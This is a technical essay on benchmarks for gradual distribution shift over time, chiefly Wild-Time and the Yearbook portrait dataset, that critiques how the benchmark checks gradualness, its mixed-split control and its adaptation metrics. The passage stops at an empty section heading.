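# Benchmarks for gradual distribution shift over time

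## What gradual shift is and what is claimed about it

Developers train a machine-learning model on past examples, and usually estimate how well it will do on new ones by testing it on a random part of the data that they held back from training. The estimate is good only as long as the new examples resemble the old. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data on which it is tested or used. A *temporal shift* is a difference that comes from the passage of time, as when medical treatments change, the news covers different subjects, or people dress differently.

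Several benchmarks (shared datasets with fixed scoring rules, on which researchers compare methods) measure the damage by training models on data from earlier years and testing them on data from later ones. Yao, Choi and colleagues assembled five dated datasets for the best known, *Wild-Time* (2022). They chose data that change slowly, and one reason they gave is that models extrapolate better from slow change than from sudden change. This claim could be true for some meanings of "gradual" and "extrapolate" and false for others.

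### A century of school portraits

One of the five datasets, from *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015), is a good running example. It contains 37,921 front-facing photographs of graduating students from American high school yearbooks published between 1905 and 2013. The format hardly varies, so the changes are mostly in the people. Women's hair goes from finger waves in the 1930s to pin curls, then to the "winged" flip of the 1960s and the perms of the 1980s. Men wear a suit throughout. Smiles broaden rapidly from the 1900s to the 1950s, shrink somewhat into the 1960s, and then broaden again. The student body also changes, as the share of American 18-year-olds who finished high school rose from under 10% in the early 1900s to almost 50% by the end of the 1960s.

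Yao and colleagues used the portraits from 1930 onwards to test whether a model could predict a student's recorded gender, male or female, from a small greyscale picture. They trained models on the years up to 1970. Ordinary training (*empirical risk minimization*, or ERM) ignores the dates and minimizes the average error over all the training data. The resulting model was right on about 98% of held-out pictures from the training years (its *in-distribution accuracy*) and on 79.5% of pictures from later years (its *out-of-distribution accuracy*).

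### What can change

Here *x* is the input (the picture), *y* is the label (the gender), and P_t(*x*, *y*) is the probability of meeting a given picture with a given label in year *t*. The distribution has shifted between years *t* and *u* if P_t and P_u differ. The joint probability can be factored as P(*x*)P(*y*|*x*) or P(*y*)P(*x*|*y*), and shifts are usually named according to which of these factors has changed.

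*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, P(*x*), while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Broader smiles are an example, as long as a smile carries no information about gender that the rest of the picture lacks. *Label shift* is a change in how common each label is, P(*y*), while the pictures within each label look the same as before. This would happen if girls came to make up a smaller share of graduates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists medical screening and fraud detection as places where label shift occurs naturally. The relation between inputs and labels, P(*y*|*x*), can also change. If long hair marks a student as a girl in 1955 and boys then start growing theirs, the same blurry picture deserves a less confident answer, or a different one. Researchers who work on data streams call any change in the joint distribution *concept drift*.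 They call it "real" drift when the relation changes and "virtual" drift when only the inputs do, as Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*.

These categories are not fully separate, because one kind of change can cause another. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% chance of a defect. The factory then halves the defect rate of one product. The mix of products stays the same, but the change in the relation between product and defect lowers the overall defect rate from 10% to 7.5%. In real data, several of these changes usually occur together, and Yao and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not separate covariate shift from concept drift in their datasets.

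### Time compared with other shifts

Most earlier benchmarks dealt with shifts unrelated to time. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes data as a mixture of *domains*, such as hospitals, cameras or countries, each with its own distribution. In *domain shift*, the test domains are absent from the training data, as when a model is trained on portraits from some schools and tested on portraits from others. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain occurs in the training data but in different proportions, and the usual score is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as one region of the country.

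Temporal shift fits the same mathematics if we treat each year as a domain. Training on the years before 1971 and testing on the years after is then domain shift. Koh and colleagues treat satellite images this way, in a single task that combines unseen years with familiar regions. Unlike hospitals, years have a natural order, which a method may be able to exploit. That order doesn't guarantee steady change, though, and the definition in Wild-Time allows two consecutive periods to have identical distributions.

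### Sudden, incremental and mixed

A *sudden shift* is complete in one step, as when a school board hires a new photographer and every portrait from that year on has different lighting. *Gradual shift* is the general term for change spread over many small steps, and it comes in two forms.

In *incremental drift* the data pass through intermediate forms. The average smile of 1930 lies between those of 1910 and 1950, and the pictures in between show half-smiles. In *mixture drift* old and new forms coexist while the share of the new grows. A few girls arrive with the new haircut and more have it the next year, but no haircut is halfway between the old and the new. In *Evaluation for Regressive Analyses on Evolving Data Streams*, Sun, Gomes and colleagues (2025) show the difference as sequences, with *a* for the old source of data and *b* for the new one. A sudden shift runs *a a a b b b*. Mixture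 drift runs *a a b a b b a b b*, and incremental drift has a middle stretch of examples from sources that are neither *a* nor *b*. Webb and colleagues define mixture drift with a formula in which the distribution at time *t* is (1 − f_t) times the old one plus f_t times the new one, with f_t rising from 0 to 1.

The word "gradual" has different meanings in different literatures. In 2010 Žliobaitė complained, in *Learning under Concept Drift*, that people were using it for two types of change, and she reserved it for the type in which data come from a mixture of the old and new sources. Much of the data-stream literature has followed her, including Khan and Sadaoui (2026) in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. But one of their examples of "gradual" drift is slowly degrading machinery, which looks much more like the other, incremental type. Wild-Time uses the word for any slow change.

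| What happens | Unambiguous name | Žliobaitė; Khan and Sadaoui | Webb and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change is complete in one step | sudden shift | sudden drift | abrupt drift | sudden shift |
| The data pass through intermediate forms | incremental drift | incremental drift | gradual drift, and also "incremental" if it heads steadily for the end state | gradual shift |
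| Old and new coexist and the new share grows | mixture drift | gradual drift | probabilistic drift, which may also be gradual | gradual shift |

The distinction affects results as well as vocabulary, because whether a step is "small" depends on how it is measured. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) calls a shift gradual when the distance between consecutive distributions stays below some small number, even if the distance from first to last is large. The paper uses the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the farthest any example has to move when the examples in two distributions are matched to keep that maximum as small as possible. If 1% of girls switch to a clearly different haircut each year, few pictures change, but the yearly distance is as large as the whole difference between the two haircuts. Smiles change slightly in nearly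 every picture each year, so the yearly distance is tiny even though many more pictures change. Kumar and colleagues found that their method, which adapts a model step by step without labels, gained nothing from the intermediate data when the shift came from a growing share of examples from the final distribution.

Webb and colleagues also define three quantities. The *magnitude* of a drift is the distance between its start and its end. Its *path length* is the sum of all the small steps along the way, which can be much greater than the magnitude if the distribution moves back and forth, for example if smiles broaden, shrink and broaden again between 1905 and 2013. The *drift rate* is how much the distribution, or in some definitions the correct labelling, changes from one time step to the next.

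Webb and colleagues treat the predictability of a change as separate from all of these quantities. Of the types of change they define, they regard only cycles with some constant feature, such as the period or starting time, as inherently predictable. Even a sudden change can be easy to foresee, as with Cyber Monday, their example of a very brief abrupt drift, because its date is known in advance. Slow changes can be hard to predict if the trend shifts. In 1955, extrapolating from the previous fifty years of average smiles would have wrongly predicted broader smiles in the 1960s.

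### Three tasks

Suppose it is spring 1971 and the new portraits are about to arrive. What a model's developers can do about the shift depends on what they already have.

In *tracking*, researchers have labeled portraits through 1970. They retrain the model on the recent ones and use it to predict labels for the 1971 portraits. The correct labels for 1971 then arrive, and the cycle repeats. Tracking assumes that next year will look like this year, so it doesn't require a view about where fashion is heading. Žliobaitė calls this assumption the most common one in work on concept drift, "although rarely explicitly stated". How well tracking works depends partly on the supply of labels, which in practice may come immediately, late, for only some examples, or never.

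In *unlabeled adaptation*, new pictures are available without their labels. Kumar and colleagues set up the portraits this way, using 2,000 labeled images from 1905 to 1935, then 14,000 unlabeled images up to 1969, and testing on images from 1969 to 1973. A model trained only on the labeled images fell from 98% accuracy in its own period to 75% in the test period. The natural remedy is *self-training*, which uses the model's predictions on the new pictures as labels for the next round of training. *Tempora* (2026) describes a stricter version, *fully test-time adaptation*, in which the original training data is also unavailable, leaving only the trained model and a stream of unlabeled inputs.

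In *extrapolation*, the method gets no labels or pictures from the future. It has to infer what 1971 or 1990 looks like from the sequence of earlier years. Methods built for this are called *temporal domain generalization* methods. *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022) gives the basic idea. If the world changes gradually, the parameters of an ideal model that is always up to date should change gradually too, so one can learn their path and predict their values at some date not too far ahead. Some of these methods aim only at the next period and others at any future date, a distinction that *FreKoo++* (2026) makes explicit.

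A model trained once and never updated also receives no data from the future, but it does not extrapolate in this sense because it does not continue any trend. It becomes outdated as the world changes, and this happens slowly if the world changes slowly.

### The claim

Gradualness is the last of Wild-Time's three criteria for admitting a dataset. To explain it, Yao and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks already cover sudden shifts well, then write that models can "more effectively extrapolate temporal correlations when the distribution shifts occur gradually" than when they occur suddenly. They cite no source or experiment for this claim and do not define "temporal correlations" in that section. In the abstract, they write more cautiously that models can "potentially" learn from past trends and extrapolate.

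Taken literally, the sentence is about extrapolation alone. The paper's interests are wider, however. One of its two evaluation schemes updates the model at every time step, which is close to tracking, and its closing advice is to fine-tune on labeled data from the near past together with unlabeled data from the present. A reader could fairly take the claim to cover all three tasks, so it is worth asking about each:

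- For tracking, does a model that its developers keep retraining on recent labels make fewer mistakes when the drift rate is low? Theorists have bounds on the error that depend on exactly this rate.
- For unlabeled adaptation, do unlabeled examples from the years in between help a model reach a distant year, and does the answer hold for mixture drift as well as incremental drift?
- For extrapolation, does slow change in the past make the future easier to predict when no data from it are available?

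Each of these also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Suppose fashion is measured on a single scale and moves 80 points between 1930 and 2010, either by one point a year or in a single jump. For a model frozen in 1970, gradual change puts the portraits of 2010 40 points away from its newest training data, while a jump in 1971 puts them 80 points away, so gradual shift looks better. If the jump comes in 1951 instead, the training data contain both fashions and the test years bring nothing new, so sudden shift looks better. The result depends on whether the jump falls before or after the training cut-off.

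Tracking raises a similar difficulty. With yearly retraining, the model in the gradual world is one point out of date in each of 80 years, while the model in the sudden world is 80 points out of date in a single year. If errors grow in proportion to how out of date the model is, the totals are equal, and the only advantage of gradual change is that the errors are spread over many years. Gradual change produces fewer errors in total only if a one-point shift causes less than one-eightieth of the errors that an 80-point shift does. That is plausible when most pictures are far from the boundary between the two labels, since a small shift then moves few of them across it.

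The alternative is to fix the number of years and vary only the size of the step, comparing forty years of drift at one point a year with forty years at ten points a year. The slower drift will almost certainly give better scores, but it also covers a tenth of the distance, so the result shows only that small shifts hurt less than large ones, which nobody disputes. To attribute the benefit to extrapolation, an experiment would also have to include the frozen model and show that the method that continues the trend beats it by a wider margin when the change is gradual.

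## How Wild-Time selects datasets, and whether they pass its tests

Testing the claim on real data requires datasets whose pace of change someone has checked. Wild-Time seems to provide them, because it requires the datasets it includes to change gradually. How it checked this requirement affects what we can conclude from results on these datasets.

### The three criteria

The first criterion is that the shift occurs naturally. Yao and colleagues looked for real data with timestamps, in tasks where it makes sense to train on the past and test on the future. This rules out common artificial benchmarks in which researchers rotate or recolor pictures of digits to imitate change.

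The second test is that a model trained on the earlier period must do substantially worse on the later one. Wild-Time excludes datasets without this drop, so the drops on its tasks are partly a result of selection and don't measure how often the passage of time hurts performance in general.

The third criterion, gradualness, requires "gradual performance drops between consecutive periods of time". Yao and colleagues apply it to the accuracy of trained models. They do not measure the distance between one year's data and the next, and they give no threshold at which a drop stops being gradual.

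Gradualness can also be defined on the data themselves. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, call a shift gradual if the distance between consecutive distributions never exceeds some bound ε, much as Kumar and colleagues do. Unless ε is given a value, this definition excludes very little, because any finite sequence of datasets with finite distances between them meets it if ε is large enough.

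Accuracy is an indirect measure of change and can understate or overstate a shift. If a new photographer changes the lighting in every portrait overnight but the model ignores lighting, accuracy stays level and the sudden shift goes unnoticed. If many portraits lie close to the boundary between the model's two answers, a slight change in hair pushes a large number of them across, and a small shift looks like a big one.

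The portraits could also pass the third criterion with one model and fail it with another. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared many kinds of network on the portraits and on two text datasets. Networks that relied on fine local detail had the highest in-distribution accuracy and lost accuracy fastest. Large pretrained networks, with only a small final layer trained on the task, declined more gradually.

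The length of each period also affects whether a shift looks gradual. Wild-Time treats each year of portraits as one period, whereas *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) divides the same portraits into 21 four-year periods. A fashion that takes four years to spread appears as a gradual change in yearly data but may appear as a single abrupt change in four-year data.

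### The datasets and the two protocols

Five datasets passed, and one of them supplies two tasks.

| Dataset | Task | Length of a period | Training years | Test years | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Predict a student's recorded gender from a portrait | 1 year | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 37,189 |
| FMoW-Time | Assign a satellite image to one of 62 types of land use | 1 year | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 141,696 |
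| MIMIC-IV | From hospital diagnosis and treatment codes, predict (a) readmission within 15 days, (b) death in hospital | 3 years | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 270,617 |
| HuffPost | Assign a news headline to one of 11 sections | 1 year | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 63,907 |
| arXiv | Assign the title of a research preprint to one of 172 subject categories | 1 year | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 2,057,952 |

Yao and colleagues report some of these figures inconsistently. For example, they also give the number of portraits as 33,431, and they describe three different ways of dividing the satellite images. The sizes in the table and the dates for the satellite images are the ones that match their year-by-year counts.

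Some of Wild-Time's data preparation probably made the change look smoother than it was. The original HuffPost collection has 41 news categories, and Wild-Time kept only the 11 that occur in every year. That removes one obvious type of sudden shift, a section opening or closing. Wild-Time sorted the preprints by the date of their last update, so a paper written in 2008 and revised in 2015 counts as a 2015 paper. This may be why the yearly totals vary so much, with 229,161 papers in 2009 and 56,295 in 2010. It also mixes old titles with new ones, which would blur any abrupt change in what researchers write about.

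The main protocol, *Eval-Fix*, uses one split date. Researchers train a model on everything before it and then test the model, without any updates, on each later period. If R_1, …, R_n are the scores on the n test periods, the two results are:

Avg = (R_1 + … + R_n) / n

Worst = min(R_1, …, R_n)

The worst-time score is hard to compare between datasets. Yearbook has 43 test years, most with a few hundred portraits, and the lowest of 43 noisy scores will tend to be low by chance. This effect is smaller for MIMIC-IV, which has two test blocks of roughly 60,000 records each.

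The second protocol, *Eval-Stream*, moves the split date forward one period at a time. The model trains on each new period as it comes, and researchers test it on the next K periods. K is 10 years for the portraits, 6 for satellite images and preprints, 3 for headlines, and a single three-year block for the hospital records. Write R_{t,j} for the score on period j of the model as it stood after period t, and N for the number of split dates. Then:

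Avg_stream = (1 / (N·K)) · Σ_t Σ_{j=t+1}^{t+K} R_{t,j}

Worst_stream = (1 / N) · Σ_t min(R_{t,t+1}, …, R_{t,t+K})

If the 1970 model scores 90% in nine of the next ten years and 70% in the other, 1970 contributes a score of 88% to the average and 70% to the worst-time score. Eval-Stream resembles tracking, except that tracking tests a model only one step ahead, while Eval-Stream may test it up to ten years ahead. Eval-Fix gives a method no new data, so it can test how well methods that continue a trend extrapolate.

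### How large the drops are

Yao and colleagues measured any drop by holding back a random 10% of the examples in each training period (20% for the hospital records) and comparing the score on these with the score on later periods. The table gives their results for ordinary training (ERM). The last column shows a control, the *mixed split*. All figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for death in hospital, which give the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

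| Task | Held-out data from training years | Later years, average | Later years, worst | Later years, average, mixed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 63.09 | 94.57 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 | 46.00 | 57.80 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 59.46 | 57.18 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 90.89 | 72.89 | 65.80 | 91.00 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 | 68.71 | 78.11 |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 | 44.09 | 52.12 |

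The drops range from 4 points for satellite images to 18.5 for portraits. Their mean is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-distribution score, which is less than the average drop of 20% given in the paper's abstract. Some of the drops are also uncertain. Yao and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points, and the later score for predicting death in hospital had a standard deviation of 9 points, half the size of the drop. The standard deviation for satellite images was only 0.25 points, but the leaderboard on the Wild-Time website lists a score of 51.99% for ordinary training instead of the paper's 54.07%, a difference half as large as the drop.

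The drops are also larger than a typical split would produce, because Yao and colleagues chose the split dates that gave the largest gap. They ran ordinary training on every division from 40% training and 60% test to 80% training and 20% test. Choosing dates this way is reasonable if the aim is a hard benchmark, but the cut will tend to fall just before a big change, if there is one, which works against the third criterion.

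The portraits show how much the choice of year can matter. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) trained on each year in turn and tested on the years that followed. Averaged over all starting years, ordinary training scored 94.7% in its own period and 91.8% afterwards, a gap of about 3 points, compared with 18.5 in Wild-Time. The experiments also differ in other ways, since Wild-Time trains on four decades instead of one year and tests on the next 43 years together, but 1970 was clearly an unlucky year to stop training.

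### The mixed split

A model may do worse on later data because it is out of date, or because the later data are harder for any model. For example, if boys and girls looked more alike in small greyscale photos from the 1980s, even a model trained on photos from that decade would make more mistakes.

Yao and colleagues answer this objection with the mixed split. They trained a model on examples from all years, including the test years, and tested it on the same later data as before. If the later years were harder in themselves, this model should also do badly. If it does well, the first model did badly because it had not seen those years.

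The mixed split did better on five of the six tasks. On the headlines it reached 78.11%, close to the 79.40% that ordinary training scores in its own period, so the drop shrank from 9 points to about 1. The drop shrank from 8 points to a little under 2 for the preprints and from 4 to 0.3 for the satellite images, and it disappeared for predicting death in hospital. This suggests that most of the drop on these tasks comes from not training on the later years.

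It has three problems, however. The most serious is that the training data may contain the test data. As Yao and colleagues describe the procedure, the training portion of each year is 90% of its examples, while the test set for a later year is all of its examples. Merging the training portions of all years would then put most of the test examples into the training set. A model could do well by memorizing them, which would make the later years look easier than they are.

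The second is a mix-up of methods. Yao and colleagues present the comparison as one for ordinary training, but the portrait figures they set against the mixed split (81.98% on average, 69.62% in the worst year) come from fine-tuning, which trains on each year in turn. Ordinary training scored 79.50% and 63.09%. The mixed split scores higher either way, but it is unclear which method produced its 94.57% average. Its accuracy in the worst year was only 78.57%, 16 points below that average, so at least one year of portraits stayed difficult even for a model that had trained on that year.

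On readmission, the model trained on data from the test years scored lower on those years (57.18%) than the model trained without that data (61.33%). Yao and colleagues nevertheless write that they observe large gaps on all tasks and that the gaps verify that difficulty is not the cause. By their reasoning, the readmission result suggests that difficulty is a cause, because even with data from the right years, the model was still 16 points below its score in the earlier period.

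Accuracy may be a poor measure for this task. When Yao and colleagues repeated the experiments with a third of the training data, two of the other methods scored exactly 30.29% in their worst block, with no variation between training runs. A model that gives every patient the same answer would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, giving every patient the opposite answer would have scored about 70% in that block, whereas ordinary training with the full data reached only about 63% in its better block. If a constant answer beats the trained model, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

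### The two rejected datasets

Yao and colleagues also describe two datasets they considered and left out. These exclusions are the best evidence of how they applied the criteria.

*Precipitation* consists of weather measurements from September 2018 to August 2019. The task is to assign each measurement to one of nine levels of rain or snow, with the first months used for training and the last for testing. The model scored 46.08% under the standard split and 47.56% under the mixed split. Yao and colleagues saw no clear gap and dropped the dataset. They say it violates their first criterion, although the reason they give belongs to the second.

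Rejecting Precipitation was sensible, but Wild-Time did not apply the same rule to the datasets it kept. Scores on the mixed split are higher than on the standard split by 1.5 points for Precipitation and 3.7 for the satellite images, and Wild-Time states no threshold that separates the two. For readmission, the mixed split scores 4.2 points lower than the standard one, so by the same rule it should have been rejected too.

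*Drug-BA* is the only dataset that Yao and colleagues excluded because its shift was sudden. The task is to predict how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target protein, training on data from 2013 to 2016 and testing on 2017 to 2020. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.357 under the standard split and 0.724 under the mixed split. Yao and colleagues also found that the trained model scored far below the best in-distribution score in 2017, the first test year, and concluded that the shift is sudden.

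A gap in the first test year can have at least three causes: a real jump between 2016 and 2017, harder data in 2017, or the cut itself. The cut can cause a gap because examples held out at random from the training years are closely related to some of the training data. A headline from October 2015 shares its news events with other headlines from the same week, and a binding measurement may share its protein with hundreds of others from the same laboratory. Examples from the first year after the cut suddenly lack these close matches, even if the world changes at a steady rate, so some first-year gap could appear wherever the cut is placed.

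Moving the cut can tell these apart. If the fall stays in 2017 whether training ends in 2014, 2015 or 2016, either something happened in 2017 or that year's data is hard. If the fall always comes in the first year after training ends, the cut is causing it.

Eval-Stream varies the split date, and its results for Drug-BA do not look like a single jump. In the chart that Yao and colleagues give, the average correlation over the three years after the split is between about 0.26 and 0.38 for every method and every split date. A model trained on data through 2013 is tested on 2014 to 2016, so it should have done much better than that if the only break came in 2017. The evidence is not conclusive, because the early models had little training data and the dates on the chart's axis (2004 to 2006) do not match the dataset. But it fits constant rapid change, with unfamiliar proteins and compounds every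 year, at least as well as it fits a break in 2017. Constant rapid change may be a good reason to exclude Drug-BA from a benchmark of gradual shifts, but it is a different reason from a sudden shift.

Holzinger and Colletti use a more complete version of this check, which they call a *temporal drift matrix*. They divide the timeline into periods, train one model on all data up to the end of each period, and test every model on every period. If a model has trained on a period, they test it only on the 30% of that period's examples that were held out. Each row of the matrix is a model and each column is a test period. A jump in one year would appear in the same column for every model trained only on earlier data, whereas an effect of the cut would follow the diagonal. Wild-Time's second protocol produces part of such a matrix, but Yao and colleagues report only averages and minimums from it.

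### Are the accepted datasets gradual?

Yao and colleagues claim a clear gradual decline for only three of the six tasks: satellite images, hospital readmission and in-hospital death. On these, accuracy is higher in test periods closer to the training data. On headlines and preprints, the models do best in the earliest test years. On portraits, accuracy "fluctuates significantly" and is higher for 1991 to 1996 than for 1981 to 1986.

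The hospital records have only two test blocks, so the published average and worst scores determine the score in each block. For death in hospital, the score falls from 90.9 in the training years to about 80 in the better block and 66 in the worse one, two large drops of similar size. For readmission, it falls from 73.0 to about 63 and then 59.5, so most of the loss comes immediately after the training years end. Each block covers three years, so neither result can show whether the change within a block was smooth. A new treatment that every ward adopted on one day in 2015 would look the same as one that spread over three years.

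HuffPost headlines have three test years, with an average accuracy of 70.42% and a minimum of 68.71%. No year can be above 73.8%, because the other two are at least 68.71%. The model therefore loses at least 5.6 points in the first year after training and at most 5.1 over the rest of the test period. Drug-BA has the same pattern on a larger scale. If a large first-year gap is evidence of a sudden shift in Drug-BA, it is also evidence of one in HuffPost. Otherwise, the case against Drug-BA is weaker.

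For the satellite images, how evenly the drop is spread across the test years depends on which published figures one uses. In the paper, the average is 54.07% and the worst year is 46.00%. The image counts imply five test years, so the other four must average 56.1%. That is only 2 points below the score in the training years, so one bad year accounts for half of the drop. On the Wild-Time leaderboard, the average is 51.99% and the worst year is 48.79%. The other four years then average 52.8%, and the drop looks much more even.

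Schirmer and colleagues reused both image datasets to test ways of adapting a model without labels. They describe the shift in the satellite images as rapid and the shift in the portraits as recurring. They inferred this from curves of accuracy over time, so their descriptions have the same limitation as the original criterion. But "recurring" fits what others have found in the portraits. The accuracy of a model trained on portraits up to 1970 falls on later portraits until the 1980s and then partly recovers, presumably because some of the styles it learned, or similar ones, came back.

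Holzinger and Colletti do find that accuracy on the portraits falls as the gap between training and test years grows. This is a general tendency across many starting years, so it is compatible with a recovery in the decades after one of them.

Such a recovery makes it harder to use the portraits to test extrapolation, as does the shrinking of smiles in the 1960s. When a trend reverses, any method that continues it will go wrong, however small the yearly steps, and none of the three criteria tests whether the direction of change persists. The small number of steps also makes a complicated path hard to learn. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) note in *Temporal Generalization* that public datasets are often yearly snapshots, with perhaps ten points for ten years of data.

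Yao and colleagues list as a limitation that "some sudden distribution shifts occur in our benchmark" and that they have no good way to identify the reasons for them. They planned to address this in the next version. Wild-Time is probably best described as a set of naturally dated datasets on which models lose accuracy, with most of the change spread over several years at an unmeasured pace. It has no matched set of sudden shifts for comparison, so a score can show whether a method copes with these particular changes, but not that the method would have done worse if the same changes had come suddenly.

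### Harder data or an outdated model

Iovine and colleagues take the objection about difficulty further than the mixed split does. They argue that a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy always combines the model lagging behind with the data becoming harder, and they propose measures to separate the two. As evidence that the portraits became harder, they reduce the pictures' features to two dimensions and plot them by decade. Boys and girls form separate clusters in 1955 to 1964 and overlap increasingly afterwards.

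Write A(t, τ) for the accuracy, on data from year τ, of a model trained at year t. Everything starts from the *Temporal Transfer Ratio*:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ), with values above 1 set to 1

The denominator is the accuracy of the same method when it is trained at the target year. Iovine and colleagues call this an "oracle". If the 1970 model scores 72% on portraits from 1980 and the 1980 model scores 90% on them, the ratio is 0.8. If both score 72%, the ratio is 1. Training on 1980 data would not have helped in that case, so the low accuracy must come from the data or from the method's general weakness.

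The *Temporal Adaptation Score* does the same for the next n years together:

TAS_t = [A(t, t+1) + … + A(t, t+n)] / [A(t+1, t+1) + … + A(t+n, t+n)]

The *Stability Horizon* is the largest number of years h for which g(t, t+h) is at least some chosen level δ. It is meant to measure how long a model remains usable. Because the definition takes the largest h, it also counts any years in which the model falls below δ before recovering. Such a dip and recovery could easily happen with the portraits.

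The *Drift Horizon* is the number of years until a decline becomes evident. It adds up deviations from the starting accuracy, after subtracting a small tolerance ε for noise:

S_0 = 0, and S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

The horizon is the first h at which S_h exceeds a threshold λ. Suppose accuracy starts at 90% and falls to 85%, 82% and 80%, with ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.15. The sum grows to 0.03, 0.09 and 0.17, so the Drift Horizon is three years. Unlike the other measures, this one uses raw accuracy, so harder data will trigger it as readily as an outdated model. Because the sum uses absolute values, an improvement in accuracy will trigger it too.

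On the satellite images, Iovine and colleagues set δ to 0.6 and λ to 0.15 and evaluated models up to six years ahead. Ordinary training had a Temporal Adaptation Score of 74.6%, a Stability Horizon of 4.5 years and a Drift Horizon of 6.7 years. For fine-tuning, the figures were 75.9%, 5.1 years and 6.4 years. A retrained model would have been considerably better, so difficulty cannot explain the whole decline. The horizons need some care, because a δ of 0.6 counts a model as stable even after it has lost 40% of the reference accuracy.

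The Drift Horizon is close to six years for most methods, but this average mostly reflects the length of the window. Iovine and colleagues entered a 7 when a model didn't cross the threshold within six years, and for fine-tuning eight of the ten starting years have a 7. This is a simpler explanation than their interpretation, that there is a common limit beyond which adaptation stops working. A-GEM, a method that rehearses stored examples, kept only 42.9% of its reference accuracy and still got a Drift Horizon of 6.3 years, because its initial accuracy was so low that it had few points to lose.

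Iovine and colleagues take their main example from the portraits around 1970. They used a pipeline that combines image features learned without labels with a classifier designed for data streams. Its accuracy fell from about 99% in its own period to 77% on the following years, yet its Temporal Adaptation Score was close to 90%. They conclude that the drop is largely due to harder data.

If 77% is nine-tenths of the reference, the reference is about 86%. The pipeline would therefore have lost 13 of the 22 points even if it had been trained at the right time. The other 9 were lost because it was out of date.

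But this division holds only for that pipeline. For ordinary training on the same portraits, the lowest accuracy on later years from any starting year was 70.3%, and the lowest Temporal Adaptation Score was 73.1%. Accuracy in the year with the lowest score was at least 70.3%, so the reference must have been at least 70.3 / 0.731, or 96%. Ordinary training therefore got its lowest score on pictures that the same method could classify almost perfectly after training at the right time. The same calculation gives at least 96% for fine-tuning. Iovine and colleagues do not give the year of the lowest score for these methods. If it was also around 1970, which seems likely given where Wild-Time's largest gap lies, the pipeline had more trouble learning the portraits even though they had not become much harder.

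The main problem that the normalization can hide is a weak reference. The "oracle" is the best that one method did at a given date rather than the best possible, so a method that learns new data badly has a low reference and gets a high ratio. Capping ratios at 1 makes this harder to notice, because a ratio above 1 means that an old model beat a new one on the new one's own data, which is a clear sign that the reference is weak.

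The ratio is also inflated on tasks with two possible answers. Guessing scores 50% on the portraits, which is already a ratio of 0.58 against the 86% reference. If we count only the accuracy above guessing, the pipeline kept 27 of 36 points, or 75%, instead of 90%. Whatever the reason, 23% of its answers were still wrong.

A high ratio also can't settle what "harder" means. Once boys grow their hair long too, every model may do worse, including one trained that year, and the ratio stays high. Yet the relation between picture and label has changed, which is the kind of temporal shift the benchmark is about. The ratio can show that retraining would not have helped, but it can't show that no shift occurred.

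Because the Temporal Adaptation Score is an average, it can also hide a sudden shift. Suppose two models have the same constant reference accuracy. One keeps 95% of it in each of ten years. The other keeps all of it for five years and then drops to 90% for the next five. Both score 95%, although the second went through a sudden shift. A table of ratios for every pair of years would show the difference. Iovine and colleagues print such a table for fine-tuning on the satellite images, but for the portraits they give only the yearly scores.

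## What other benchmarks test and leave out

Yao and colleagues left sudden shifts to existing benchmarks. But to isolate the effect of gradualness, a benchmark needs two versions of the same task, one where the data move away from their starting point in small steps and one where they move just as far in a single jump.

### Hospitals, cameras and other groups without an order

Koh and colleagues created the shifts in WILDS by splitting data by source. One task is to detect tumors in tissue images from five hospitals. A model is trained on images from some of the hospitals and tested on images from another, and its accuracy falls from 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals to 70.3% on those from the unfamiliar one. In a subpopulation task, detecting toxic online comments, accuracy is 92.2% on average but 56.0% for the demographic group where the model does worst.

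Hospitals and demographic groups have no natural order, so benchmarks that shift between them can test whether a model still performs well after a sudden change, but not whether a history of earlier changes helps it handle the next one.

Like Wild-Time, WILDS includes only datasets on which models lose a lot of accuracy, but it measures the loss more carefully. Where there is enough data, WILDS replaces some of the training examples with examples from the test domains (a mixed split) and tests the model only on the remaining test-domain examples. This keeps the training set about the same size and separate from the test set, whereas the two seem to overlap in Wild-Time.

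A language model trained on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 to predict star ratings from the text scored 75.0% on the training reviews and 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2018. That comparison alone would have suggested that the model improved over time. But a model trained on reviews from the later years did better on the same test, by at most 1.1 points. With Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 71.4% on the training years (2006 to 2013) to 76.0% on 2014 to 2019, and the model trained on later reviews had an advantage of at most 3.1 points. In both cases the later reviews were easier, which hid a small loss from being out of date.

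Koh and colleagues left both year splits out of WILDS because performance dropped so little on them. Requiring a large drop is reasonable for a benchmark meant to be difficult, but if gradual shift is often harmless, this rule excludes the tasks that would best show it.

### Sequences with artificial boundaries

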